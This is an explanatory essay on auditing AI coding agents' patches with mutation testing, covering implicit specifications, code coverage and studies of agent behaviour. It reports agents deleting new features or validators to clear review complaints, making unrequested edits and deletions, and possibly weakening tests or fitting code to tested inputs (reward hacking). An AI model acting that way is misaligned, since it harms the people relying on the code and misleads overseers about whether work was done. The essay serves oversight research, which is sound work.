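# Using mutation testing to audit whether AI-written code preserves implicit specifications

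## Background: tests, AI coding agents and the case for auditing with mutants

Mutation testing measures how well a program's tests detect faults. A tool plants small faults in copies of the program, one per copy, and counts how many make a test fail. The technique dates from the 1970s, and programmers have mostly used it to improve their tests. It may also help people check changes made by AI systems that edit software. Such a change can pass every test and still break something that people relied on. The planted faults show how much the passing tests could have detected.

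### Coding agents, patches and tests

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, edits and runs code over many steps with little supervision. A developer gives it a task in ordinary language, such as a bug report, and the agent searches the files, makes edits, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. It returns a patch (also called a diff), the set of edits that turns the original program, or parent version, into the new one. On most teams, a patch reaches the shared program through a pull request, a proposal that colleagues read and comment on before someone accepts it, in a process called code review.

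A unit test is a short piece of code that calls one part of the software with chosen inputs and checks the result. A test suite is all of a program's tests, and teams commonly run it automatically on every proposed patch. A test can fail only on the inputs it tries, so *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, advises reviewers to treat a pass as evidence about the tested behaviour, not as proof that the old and new programs are equivalent.

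*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examines patches that 18 recent models wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks with tests attached. The models solved between 64% and 89% of the tasks. The researchers took the successful patches, undid them one block of edits at a time and reran the task's tests after each reversal. On average, 11% of the blocks in a patch made no difference to the tests. But when the researchers probed such blocks with extra inputs, 89% of them changed what the program does, for example by making it raise an error on some nearby input. In developers' own patches for the same tasks, about 14% of blocks made no difference to the tests, so the result reflects the limited reach of the tests at least as much as any habit of the agents.

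Older models did badly at preserving behaviour even when that was the whole task. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) had six of them refactor programs, which means restructuring code without changing what it does, and compared the old and new versions on many generated inputs. Among the 3,538 rewrites that compiled and finished in time, some from every model behaved differently from the original. Codestral did worst, changing behaviour in about 35% of cases despite explicit instructions to avoid unsafe rewriting. Today's models are far stronger, so that rate is not a reliable estimate for them.

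### Review as the scarce step

Gaps in a test suite matter less when someone who knows the program reads each patch carefully. Such reading is now scarce. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in the summer of 2026. Among those who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews and 22% found it easier. Some 47% said they now more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but disrupted how people usually view their mail, which the team realised only after the change had gone in.

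Using AI for review as well has not obviously relieved the pressure. Most of the developers who did so thought it made their reviews better and faster, but Newman and colleagues found that no measure of its use was associated with less difficulty in keeping up. Heavy workloads may lead people to adopt AI review, so the correlation is weak evidence either way. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reports a smaller survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review. In it, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote.

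In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Successive generations of AI tools, up to autonomous agents, together raised commits (saved sets of edits) by 180% but software releases by only 30%. The economists attribute the difference to human bottlenecks later in the process.

Organisations disagree about whether humans should review code. The company StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review it, while the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, require human review of every pull request. Automated checks are the only safeguard left under StrongDM's policy, and Debian's policy still depends heavily on them whenever the reviewer is tired or in a hurry.

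### Scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of making a system respect goals that are impractical to check often. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. The real goal is a result that the user would be happy with after a few hours of inspection. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the trainers rely on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, but these do not perfectly track the real goal. In software, a careful reading by someone who knows the program corresponds to the hours of inspection, and a passing test suite corresponds to the floor with no visible dirt.

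The same paper describes negative side effects, which apply to code just as directly. An objective that covers only one aspect of an environment implies indifference to all the others. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way, and listing every possible vase in advance may not be feasible.

Later definitions of scalable oversight put more weight on ability than on expense. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. It also found that people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant answered hard exam and reading questions better than either the people or the assistant did alone. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for weaker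 AI systems that supervise stronger ones. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) covers both kinds of difficulty, since the obstacles to supervision it lists include agents that produce work faster than people can check it and tasks that lie beyond what the reviewer knows.

For code, speed and volume are the more immediate problems. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the volume of AI-written code quickly exceeds what people can thoroughly oversee. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz defines scalable oversight as ensuring that people's ability to verify code grows as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. OpenAI responded by training a model to review code, and by October 2025 that model was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. An audit with mutants has the same aim, but it judges code by running tests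 instead of relying on a model's opinion.

### Mutation testing

A mutation tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a "greater than" sign turned into "less than" or a deleted statement. The tool then runs the test suite on every mutant. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program but fails on the mutant. A mutant that no test kills survives. Results are usually summarized as a mutation score, the share of mutants that the suite kills, excluding those that behave exactly like the original. In *Mutation Testing Advances*, a survey of some 500 papers, Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues (2017) reason that people should not be confident in tests that fail to reveal artificial defects. A surviving mutant also shows testers a particular line that could change without any test failing.

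### The refund function

For example, an online shop might have a function that refunds money on an order. It receives the order, the amount to refund and a key that identifies the request. The order records how much the customer paid, how much the shop has refunded so far and the keys from earlier requests.

```
refund(order, amount, key):
1   if key in order.seen:
2       return order.refunded
3   if amount > order.paid - order.refunded:
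4       raise an error
5   add key to order.seen
6   add amount to order.refunded
7   return order.refunded
```

Lines 3 and 4 reject any refund larger than what remains of the payment. Lines 1, 2 and 5 handle repeated requests. When a network drops a reply, the program waiting for it will often send its request again. The function recognises the repeat by its key, which is the same as before, and returns the running total without issuing a second refund.

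The suite has two tests. The first checks that refunding 30 to a customer who has paid 100 returns 30. The second checks that refunding 150 on a fresh order of 100 raises an error. Neither test sends the same key twice, and no document mentions repeated keys.

Now suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy the function, and the agent drops lines 1, 2 and 5:

```
refund(order, amount, key):
3   if amount > order.paid - order.refunded:
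4       raise an error
6   add amount to order.refunded
7   return order.refunded
```

Refunding 30 still returns 30, and refunding 150 still raises an error, so both tests pass. The new version is shorter and easier to read. But if a request for 30 arrives twice, the customer now receives 60. The remaining check does not catch this because 60 is less than the 100 the customer paid.

Paying a repeated request only once was an implicit specification, which is behaviour that people rely on or want from a program but that no document describes and no test checks. The patch removed this behaviour and still passes every existing test, which we call a silent removal.

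Mutants of the parent version would have exposed the weak spot before the agent began. Reversing the comparison in line 3 gives a mutant that raises an error on the refund of 30, so the first test kills it. Deleting line 5 gives a mutant that never stores a key, and it survives because both tests still pass.

### The case for the audit

An audit built on this idea would start with the parent version. A tool generates mutants of it and runs the suite on them, and a person or another agent writes new tests until the suite kills the survivors. The coding agent makes its change only after this, and the strengthened suite then runs on the patch. A failing test signals that the patch altered some behaviour. If every test passes, that is supposed to show that the patch preserved the behaviour people relied on. This inference depends on six premises, and the evidence on each follows.

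1. The unstated requirements that matter are behaviours a test can check. Paying a repeated request once is such a behaviour, because a test can send the request twice and look at the total. A wish that the code stay easy for newcomers to understand is harder to put in that form.

2. A suite that kills the parent version's mutants would fail if an agent removed such a behaviour. In the example, a third test could refund 30 twice with the same key and require the answer 30 both times. It kills the mutant without line 5, which returns 60 the second time, and it fails on the agent's rewrite for the same reason. The general claim is bolder, since a mutant differs from the original in one small way and an agent may rewrite whole files. The method's founders offered two ideas in its support. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, assume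 that a competent programmer's program is either correct or close to a correct one. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, proposed the coupling effect: tests that uncover simple errors are in many cases also effective at uncovering much more complex ones.

3. People can tell unwanted changes from intended ones cheaply. If the shop decides to allow goodwill payments above the purchase price, the test that refunds 150 ought to fail, and someone has to recognise that failure as harmless. The condition that Trębacz and colleagues set for their AI reviewer applies here too. The chance that a warning is right, times the cost it saves, should outweigh the cost of checking it plus the chance that it is wrong times the damage a false alarm does.

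4. The tests state what people want, not merely what the code does. After a refund of 30 and a separate refund of 20, the function returns 50, the running total. Perhaps the shop wants that, or perhaps it wanted 20 and nobody noticed. A test written by running the code and copying down its answer would demand 50 in either case. The premise comes under most strain when a single agent writes the code, writes its tests and then judges them, the situation in which *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) considers deliberate mutation especially important.

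5. The agent does not shape its work to fit the audit. An agent under pressure to produce a passing suite could weaken a test, or write code that handles the tested inputs and little else. That would be reward hacking, scoring well on the measure of success without doing what the measure stands for. Trębacz and colleagues watch for a version of it in their own system, where the writer and the reviewer of the code are the same underlying model, and they concede that no clean direct measurement exists.

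6. The cost in computing and attention stays small as the code grows. Each mutant needs its own run of at least some tests. With 1,000 mutants and a suite that takes ten minutes, running everything on everything would occupy one machine for about a week. Each survivor also needs someone to decide whether it reveals a missing test, and the audit exists because people's time for such decisions had already run short.

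## Implicit specifications and how coding agents break them

A program has far more behaviours than anyone has written down, and people care about only some of them. The audit's first premise is that a test can check the unstated requirements that matter. Judging that premise requires a definition that separates those requirements from the program's other behaviours, and some hard cases to try it on.

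### What an implicit specification is

The written requirement for the refund function is what the task, documentation and comments state, which is almost nothing. Its actual behaviour is everything the code does on every input, including the wording of the error message. The owner may want something different from both, since the shop might have preferred the latest refund to the running total. The implicit specification includes paying a repeated request only once, but it covers the wording of the error message only if another program searches for a phrase in it.

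Set notation makes this more exact. Let A be the behaviours of the parent version, R those that people rely on or want, D those that a document states and T those that a test checks. With the backslash meaning "without",

implicit specification = R \ (D ∪ T)

Because a silent removal passes every existing test, it can affect only

(A ∩ R) \ T

which is behaviour that the parent version has, that people rely on and that no test checks. The two sets overlap without coinciding. If a manual describes some behaviour but no test checks it, an agent can remove it silently even though it was written down. If people want a feature that nobody has built, the feature is part of the implicit specification, but no patch can remove it.

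People leave requirements unstated for ordinary reasons. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the tests that benchmarks use to grade coding agents, compares this to conversation, where speakers omit what they expect any listener to infer, and to the way customers never mention the "must-be" features they take for granted. For example, few shops would think to write down that a payment system must not pay the same refund twice.

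Some requirements exist only as a team's habits. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) mentions rules about which part of a program may use which other part, and rules that every new command must come with its own test. Such rules often appear only in contributor guides, if anywhere. Other requirements arise after the code is finished, because outside programs that use a library may come to rely on details its developers never chose deliberately. When agents write the code, a requirement can also come from an earlier request that the agent carried out in a conversation it can no longer see.

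### The gap between the tests and the task

Yao and colleagues describe untested requirements with three nested sets. Each task in a coding benchmark has a prompt P, a set of tests T₀ and a reference solution G, which is often the patch that a human developer wrote. If B(X) stands for the behaviours that X pins down, then for a well-formed task

B(T₀) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

The tests check only part of what the task requires. The reference solution does everything the task requires, plus some things its author happened to choose. B(P) includes what the prompt states and what follows from the prompt combined with the existing program's documented behaviour.

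Suppose the task is to tidy the refund function and the reference solution is a careful developer's version. B(T₀) contains only the results of the suite's two tests. B(P) also contains the protection against repeated requests, because tidying code should not change how much money the shop pays out. B(G) contains all of this plus the exact text of the error.

A silent removal has to lie in B(P) \ B(T₀), the required behaviour that no test checks. A test would fail if the lost behaviour were in B(T₀), and dropping it would be legitimate if it were outside B(P). In practice, tests often miss required behaviour. Yao and colleagues found that 34.4% of the passing patches they audited violated some requirement of the task, though many of those violations may be failures to build new behaviour rather than removals of existing behaviour.

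In ordinary work there is no reference solution to compare the agent's code with. The parent version is a partial substitute, but it lacks what the agent was asked to add and still has what the agent was asked to change. The behaviour at risk is the part of the parent version's behaviour that the task requires but the tests don't check.

The boundary of B(P) is also unclear. One benchmark task asked for output destinations written after a colon, as in `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`. The reference solution handles file names that themselves contain a colon, but many agents' patches fail on them. The prompt does not mention such names and no test includes one, so it is unclear whether the task required handling them. When more than half of the models usually skip an unstated requirement, Yao and colleagues blame the prompt and do not count the failure against the agents.

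They concede that agents may recognise a requirement and skip it anyway, since agents earn no test-based reward for untested behaviour. This is a serious weakness for silent removals, because if most models tend to drop some kind of safeguard, a majority rule will class that safeguard as ambiguous and not count its removal as a violation. An audit of existing code can use better evidence, because the agent can read the safeguard in the parent version. The refund function has no documentation, but lines 1, 2 and 5 clearly show that someone meant to handle repeated keys.

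### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose the shop's support staff have discovered that a refund of −30 reverses a mistaken refund of 30. This works by accident. A negative amount never exceeds what remains of the payment, so line 3 raises no error and line 6 lowers the total. An agent then tidies the function and adds a rule that amounts must be positive. Both tests pass, but the staff can no longer correct mistakes this way. The old behaviour belongs to the implicit specification because people rely on it, even though the owner may call it a bug. A simple test can detect the change by refunding 30 and then −30 and checking that the total is 0.

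The test does not show whether the change is welcome. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) presents a benchmark of library updates that broke the programs built on them. Because a deliberate change to a library can invalidate tests of the old behaviour, every case includes a repair whose edited tests record the intended behaviour after the update. A developer had already decided what that behaviour should be, whereas nobody has done so when an agent has just proposed a patch.

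A check that can never fire is harder to classify. For example, an extra line after line 6 could raise an error if the total refunded exceeds the amount paid, which line 3 already prevents. If an agent deletes the extra line, the function still gives the same result on every input, so no test can detect the loss. Programmers keep such checks in case someone later breaks code like line 3. The definition excludes this check because it doesn't affect the program's present behaviour, but a careful owner might well want it.

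A check can be redundant in daily use and still be testable. If every caller in the shop already limits the refund amount, lines 3 and 4 never stop a real refund. A test that calls the refund function directly with 150 will still detect their removal, but a test that goes through the shop's web page will not.

People rely on speed, but tests that check only results do not measure it. If the order stores its keys in a structure built for fast lookup, finding a key takes about the same time however many there are. If an agent switches to a plain list, the code returns the same answers but takes longer as the list grows. A test can store 100,000 keys and set a time limit, but timings vary with the machine and its load, so the team must choose a loose limit or accept false alarms. Counting operations, such as database queries per request, gives steadier results. Someone has to know that the guarantee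 exists before they can write either kind of test.

The last case is a check that the task asks the agent to remove, such as the refund limit once the shop allows goodwill payments. People relied on that limit until now but no longer want it, so R has to describe what people want after the change, and a patch that keeps the limit is faulty. If a patch that lifts the limit also drops the protection against repeated requests, that should still count as a silent removal, even though the test of the old limit now fails. The definition therefore has to exempt tests that the task makes obsolete.

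Premise 1 therefore holds in a narrower form. Tests can detect the loss of any behaviour that changes a result and, with more effort, a loss of speed, but not the loss of a safeguard that is redundant today. Ordinary tests also miss breaches of rules about how code is arranged, because a program can break these rules and still return all the right answers. Most of the defects in Wynter's study were breaches of project rules, such as a data module importing web code. Nine free analysis tools, run with their standard settings, found only 8 of the 31 defects.

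### Deleting code to clear a complaint

Wynter's main experiment tested what agents do about such breaches. Wynter prepared 25 pull requests for ten open-source projects. Each pull request added a small, plausible feature and contained one to three planted defects. Wynter then told three Anthropic models, working through the company's coding agent Claude Code, to review the changes, fix any problems and keep the edits minimal. Each model tried each pull request five times, for a total of 125 runs per model.

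A run counted as a removal if the defect was gone but the agent had deleted or emptied a non-test file that the pull request added, or had undone the renaming that was the point of the pull request. Wynter repeated the experiment with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker that reports where a rule violation occurs and what a repair should achieve. The checker can also warn the agent when a newly added file disappears, and Wynter ran it with and without this warning.

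| Model | Runs with the feature removed, working alone | With the checker, deletion warning off | With the checker, deletion warning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 of 125 | 19 of 125 | 7 of 125 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 of 125 | 29 of 125 | 2 of 125 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 of 125 | 17 of 125 | 0 of 125 |

Fable, the largest model, removed the feature in 35% of its runs when it worked alone. If success meant only that the defect was gone, its success rate would have been 80%, but it repaired the defect and kept the feature in 45% of runs. Wynter also included five pull requests with no defect, and Fable deleted the feature in 5 of its 25 runs on those.

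Wynter's company sells CodeAssure, so the whole comparison warrants caution, especially the columns that involve the checker. Wynter wrote the defects and the scoring rules before any agent ran, and has published the outcome of every run. The agents' edits are available only under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders cannot easily rescore them.

The removed features were new and nobody yet relied on them, so these are not silent removals in the strict sense. The agents could not compile code or run tests, and Wynter did not run the projects' tests afterwards. The defect was usually in a newly added file, so deleting that file was the shortest way to follow the instruction literally. The 35% figure describes how readily an agent deletes new code when asked to make a problem go away, and it would be a mistake to apply it to routine changes.

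A smaller finding from the same study is closer to the refund example. Wynter inspected 851 runs that the scoring program had accepted as repairs, including some from a comparison with another review tool. In 21 of them, the agent had kept the file but deleted the validator in it, which rejected malformed data, and nothing elsewhere in the program did the same job. The deletion resolved the complaint, about an import that broke a layering rule, and the code still compiled. The checker's deletion warning detects only missing or emptied files, so it did not cover these cases, and 8 of the 21 occurred with the warning switched on. All 21 came from two pull requests, so they show that this kind of loss happens but give little idea of how common it is.

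### Keeping code that should go

Other evidence points the opposite way. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' patches from five leading entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with the developers' own patches for the same tasks, using a language model to classify the agents' patches. Of 1,703 patches that passed the tests, 494 (29.0%) kept logic that the developer had removed, adding a condition or bypass around it. In the most common form, the new condition handles the case in the bug report, and the old code still runs for every other input.

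On tasks that all five entries solved, the agents edited the right file for more than 92% of the lines the developer had deleted, but they removed the exact line only 45% to 52% of the time.

Ebrahimi and colleagues then chose 34 tasks in which deletion made up a large part of the developer's patch, and added a check to each that fails if a particular piece of the deleted code remains. Of 136 attempts by four newer models, 63.2% passed the original tests, and only 41.9% passed both those tests and the added check. The check searches the source code without running the program, so it rejects any patch that keeps the old line, even one that behaves correctly. The researchers acknowledge that some of the rejected patches may be valid repairs. The drop of 21 points shows how rarely ordinary tests check that code was removed, but it should not be taken as a count of faulty programs.

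The findings of Wynter and of Ebrahimi and colleagues are compatible because their agents faced different situations. Wynter's agents were reviewing new code that they had been told might contain problems. Ebrahimi and colleagues' agents were fixing old code, and the bug report did not call for deleting anything. The agents may have behaved differently because agents do whatever satisfies the check they can see. Deleting a new file clears a complaint about it, while wrapping old code in a condition is a fairly safe way to keep old tests passing. Neither study tested this explanation.

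Reluctance to delete code offers some protection against silent removal, since old code that stays in place usually keeps working, but this protection may not last. Ebrahimi and colleagues also built a benchmark of 200 tasks that only require deleting code. GPT-4.1 left required deletions incomplete in 114 tasks, while the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 20. However, the number of tasks in which the model made every required deletion but also an invalid edit rose from 14 with GPT-4.1 to 32 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In more than half of its failures, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted too much.

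Training produced a similar trade-off. When the researchers added deletion examples to a small model's training data, incomplete deletions fell from 80.4% to 66.5% of tasks, but excessive deletions rose from 10.6% to 16.8%. One family of models improved on both measures. Still, a model trained to delete more needs closer checking for code it should have kept.

### Broken invariants, missing guards and unrequested edits

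*OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) provides categories for describing how patches break implicit specifications. The researchers collected plausible but wrong patches to test whether agents could write tests that reject them, and used a language model to sort 100 of the Python patches into categories. One category covers broken contracts and invariants, which are conditions that must hold every time the program runs. Examples include splitting a write that should happen all at once into several steps, and changing a default value or the order of results without justification. Another category covers patches that remove or reverse guards, such as a check that a user has an active account or a usable password.

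Sonwane and colleagues report that most of the sampled patches made more changes than necessary and that a significant number violated a contract or invariant. They do not name guard removal among the leading categories. These frequencies have little bearing on current agents because some of the patches were failed attempts by small, older models and others contained bugs that a model had inserted on purpose. The sample also included only incorrect patches, so it cannot show how often an ordinary patch breaks an invariant or drops a guard.

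Stronger models still damage safeguards when asked to restructure code. Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026), in *REFINE*, had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 refactor 450 Java files each, with instructions that listed the public methods to preserve. The rewrites removed about 70% of the warning signs of poor design that an analysis tool had detected. But some rewrites also changed calls that stop a program when a condition fails, and some removed public methods that other files might use. The models saw one file at a time, without the tests or the rest of the program, which makes such losses more likely than in normal work with an agent. The workflow's check required a rewrite to keep at least 85% of the methods, so a large file could lose several and still pass.

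*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) measured the unrequested changes agents made when given small jobs with clear limits, such as deleting a named file or moving a function to another file without altering it. Across ten combinations of agent and model, the agents changed the function's body in 3.5% to 38% of these file-management cases and deleted files they had not been asked to delete in 3.5% to 24%. They changed a function's signature, meaning its name and the inputs it accepts, in no more than 4.5% of cases.

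When agents wrote new functions, one combination made unintended changes to the "body" in 59.33% of cases. This figure covers only changes to the docstring, the explanatory text at the top of a function, because the code itself was supposed to be new. Editing a docstring does not normally change what a program does, but it can erase the only written statement of a requirement, which then becomes an implicit specification for whoever edits the function next.

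Even the file-management rates measure altered text, which does not always mean altered behaviour. The models were also from an earlier generation, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, the study establishes that agents often went beyond the edit they were asked for, and every extra edit risks losing something that no test covers.

### How often new work breaks old behaviour

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), from Amazon, comes closest of these studies to measuring silent removal in continuing work. The researchers turned the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. An agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code left by the previous request. After every submission, the researchers run tests for that request and all earlier ones. The agent never sees the tests or their results.

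Ten models attempted the chains. At least one previously passing test broke in 22.9% of chains for the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, and in 42.8% for the worst, Kimi K3. The rate per request is much lower. Of 55,545 requests in the models' first attempts, 1,153 (about 2%) passed all of their own tests but broke an earlier one. At 2% per request, about a third of 20-request chains would contain at least one such break, which is within the observed range.

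The agent mostly broke behaviour it had added for earlier requests. A language model labelled the causes of failure, and Cuadron and Gupta treat its labels as only indicative. Of the 1,251 failures it labelled as regressions and in which a previously passing test broke, 1,111 involved hidden tests from an earlier request in the same chain.

In one case, GPT-5.6 had to make some decorators (wrappers that add behaviour to a function) work together. It searched the project's history for implicit specifications and found that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit". It wrongly concluded from this that no earlier contract existed and nobody depended on the code, so it redesigned the decorators. That commit was its own work from request 8, and two of the tests for that request failed after the redesign.

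These breaks resemble silent removals because the behaviour existed, somebody wanted it, and the agent could not see the tests that would have revealed its loss. However, most of the behaviour was written down in earlier requests, so it was implicit only to an agent that could not see them. In 126 of the 1,251 failures, the only earlier tests that broke came from the original project, and where the agent could run those tests, the loss was not silent.

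The agents ran some tests before 97% of submissions, but this did little to prevent failures. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests for the current request 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again.

About 2% per request is therefore a rough guide for work of this kind. The hidden tests cover only behaviour that the original developers thought worth testing, so the figure probably leaves out some breaks. Some hidden tests were also stricter than the written requests, which may inflate it. The figure also gives every break equal weight, so a changed label in a report counts the same as a refund paid twice.

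The study cannot show whether agents are worse than people in this respect. Cuadron and Gupta kept a chain only if the developers' patches passed every hidden test at every stage, so the human failure rate is zero by construction. People might do less well in a fair comparison. Goel and colleagues found slightly more untested changes in developers' patches than in agents' patches.

None of these studies measures how often ordinary agent patches that pass the project's tests remove unwritten behaviour that people rely on. The hardest part is finding out what people rely on without asking the developers, who did not write it down. Libraries may offer a way, since the programs built on a library have their own tests, which exercise the behaviour those programs use. Running these tests on agents' patches to popular libraries would give a direct estimate for that setting, although someone would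 still have to separate the unwanted breaks from the intended ones.

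## Code coverage and why it misses removed code

Many teams judge their tests by code coverage, the share of a program that runs during testing. Measuring coverage takes one run of the test suite, whereas mutation testing takes many, so an audit with mutants is only worth the extra runs if it reveals something that coverage does not. It does for the refund function, whose coverage goes up when the agent deletes the protection against repeated requests.

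### What coverage counts

A coverage tool records which parts of a program run during the tests. The simplest measure is line coverage, which is nearly the same as statement coverage:

line coverage = lines that run at least once / all executable lines

Branch coverage, or decision coverage, measures how many of the possible outcomes of each decision the tests exercise. An `if` has two branches, one for when its condition is true and one for when it is false.

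branch coverage = branches taken at least once / all branches

Branch coverage is stricter than line coverage. When an `if` has no `else`, a single test in which the condition is true can run every line, but it takes only one of the two branches. Multiple condition coverage is stricter still. It requires a test for every combination of the conditions inside a decision, so a decision with n conditions needs 2ⁿ tests. The aviation standard DO-178C requires a related measure, modified condition/decision coverage, for the most critical aircraft software.

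All of these measures record only which code ran. A test normally checks a result with an assertion, a statement that makes the test fail if the result differs from the expected one, but coverage is the same with or without it. Suppose a tester adds a third test to the refund suite that refunds 30 twice with the same key but contains no assertion. The suite now runs all seven lines of the parent version and takes all four branches, so line and branch coverage both reach 100%. The agent's rewrite pays the customer 60, but the new test still passes because it doesn't check the amount.

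Schuler and Zeller (2013), in *Checked coverage*, describe a test in Jaxen, a Java library, that ran 83% of the statements in a parser but never checked what the parser returned. The test was meant only to confirm that a list of inputs raised no errors, and no other test in the main suite ran that parser.

Tests without assertions can still detect crashes. If the third test refunded 60 twice, it would fail, because the rewrite would raise an error on the second request, when only 40 of the payment remained. When Schuler and Zeller removed the assertions from seven Java test suites, the suites still detected 54% of the mutants they had detected before, mostly through crashes. But refunding 30 twice causes no crash, so detection depends on which amounts the tester chooses.

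### Coverage before and after the rewrite

Of the original two tests, the one for a refund of 30 executes lines 1, 3, 5, 6 and 7 of the parent version, and the one for a refund of 150 executes lines 1, 3 and 4. Neither reaches line 2. The agent's rewrite contains only lines 3, 4, 6 and 7, and the two tests execute all of them.

| | Parent version | Agent's rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | 6 of 7 (86%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
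| Branch coverage | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Pays a repeated request only once | Yes | No |

Nobody improved the tests. Coverage rose because the agent deleted code that the tests ran less thoroughly than the rest. More generally, suppose a program has n lines, of which c run during the tests. A patch deletes d lines, of which k used to run, and the remaining lines run as before. Line coverage then changes from c/n to (c − k)/(n − d), which is an increase whenever

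k/d < c/n

Deleting code raises coverage if the tests ran a smaller share of the deleted lines than of the whole program. Here they ran 2 of the 3 deleted lines, compared with 6 of 7 overall. Safeguards are likely to meet this condition because they exist for unusual events that tests seldom reproduce. An automatic check that rejects every patch that lowers coverage would still accept this one.

Coverage measured only on the new version cannot count removed code. Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) makes a similar point about code that nobody has written yet. In its example, a function can report success, a recoverable error or a fatal error, but the program that calls it handles only the fatal error and treats everything else as success. Tests that produce a success and a fatal error reach 100% coverage. A test that produces a recoverable error exposes the bug,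 but it appears redundant because it adds no coverage. A test that repeats a key would look just as redundant for the agent's rewrite.

### The dispute over coverage and fault detection

These examples would matter less if suites with high coverage usually caught faults anyway. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) examined this using five large Java programs. They built 31,000 suites of fixed sizes, from 3 to 3,000 tests, by randomly sampling the developers' tests. They then compared each suite's coverage with the share of mutants it killed.

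When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored the size of the test suites, coverage and mutant kills had a moderate to high correlation for most of the programs. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was typically low to moderate, though it varied a good deal between programs. For Joda Time, a date library, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, one version of the measure fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted kills no better than statement coverage did. They concluded that much of the apparent relationship arises because suites with high coverage contain more tests, and they advised against using coverage as a quality target.

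At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues reported a strong correlation across some 250 Java projects, and found that suite size did not improve the prediction. Gopinath and Holmes later addressed the contradiction with six other researchers in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that holding size fixed is misleading. Developers write tests to exercise a new feature or expose a bug, not to reach a certain number of tests, so coverage and size grow together, and fixing one necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection.

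Chen and colleagues then ran a different experiment on 231 real faults in Java programs, building suites by adding a test only if it increased coverage. These suites caught more faults than random suites of the same size, and at least as many as equally large suites chosen to kill mutants. But the suites soon covered everything the available tests could cover. After that, coverage gave no reason to add another test, whereas the surviving mutants still did. The most effective method was to maximize coverage first and then add tests to kill the remaining mutants.

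They also shrank test suites that had detected a fault. Suites that kept only enough tests to maintain the same coverage lost much of their ability to detect it, but most suites that kept enough tests to kill the same mutants still detected it.

The dispute was therefore mostly about method. Both sides' results fit the conclusion that raising coverage helps when much of a program never runs during the tests, but that high coverage gives little assurance about the code that does run.

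### Recent measurements

*Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. Tests that a language model wrote for one small Java function reached 100% line and branch coverage but killed only 4% of the mutants. The function was chosen to illustrate the problem, so 4% is not a typical rate.

Another function in the same paper, which validates dates, shows how such a gap can arise. For April, it rejects any day below 1 or above 30. Tests for days 0, 2 and 31 cover every branch of that check, but a mutant that also rejects day 1 passes all three. The model often failed to write the day 1 test that would kill this mutant.

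*Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) gives a better idea of how common such gaps are. The paper's tool, Veritas, forces the program to go the other way at each branch the tests cover, then reruns the tests that reached it. In eleven open-source Java projects, 18% of the 32,944 covered branches could be reversed without any test failing. Of the 2,609 methods (Java's functions) with full branch coverage, a third had at least one such branch. One of these methods builds a text description of a command-line option. The tests covered all eight of its branches but only checked that the text existed and began with a certain phrase, so seven of the branches could be reversed without a test failing.

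Some of these branches don't need a better test. Rahman and colleagues inspected 22 of them and found that eight, such as a shortcut that only saves time, made no difference to any relevant result. Eleven needed a different test input, and for two the tests did not check a visible difference. The last was an artefact of the measurement. The sample took two branches from each project regardless of project size, so these proportions may not hold for the other branches.

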